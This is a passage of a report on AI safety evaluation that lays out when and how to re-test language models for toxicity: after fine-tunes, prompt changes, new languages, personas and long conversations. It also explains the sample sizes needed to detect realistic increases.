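A single test before release can't cover all these changes, so the schedule below repeats the earlier measurements whenever something changes that could affect toxicity.

| When to test | What to run | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| After every fine-tune, even on harmless data | Adversarial and ordinary prompts, under the instructions used in the live service | The model just before the fine-tune |
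| After any change to the system prompt or the code that assembles it | The same prompts, with the exact text that reaches the model in the live service | The same weights under the old instructions |
| Before launching in a new language | Prompts by native speakers, including local slurs and disputes, with replies labelled by native speakers | The model before safety training, in the same language |
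| Before adding a persona | The same prompts in character, plus questions about groups the character might dislike | The same model without the persona |
| With each of the above | Long conversations with hostile and friendly users, with a label for every reply | Earlier and later replies in the same conversations |

Most of the experiments described here test a single reply, but crowdworkers got more unsafe replies late in a conversation, so the table includes long conversations. Even if the rate stayed at 0.5% per reply, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 22% chance of containing at least one toxic reply.

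The tests have to be large enough to detect a realistic change. The smallest of the five increases after fine-tuning on Dolly was 2.5 percentage points, from 3.9% to 6.4%. With 500 prompts, that difference could be chance, but with 2,000 it would be clear. A developer who can't have people label 2,000 replies after every small edit can use a fixed classifier with human spot checks, and save full human labelling for fine-tunes, new languages and new personas.

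People who download a model fine-tuned by someone else should run the first test themselves. The twelve variants in the fine-tuning study came from models with published toxicity results, but none of the variants' creators had published safety results of their own.
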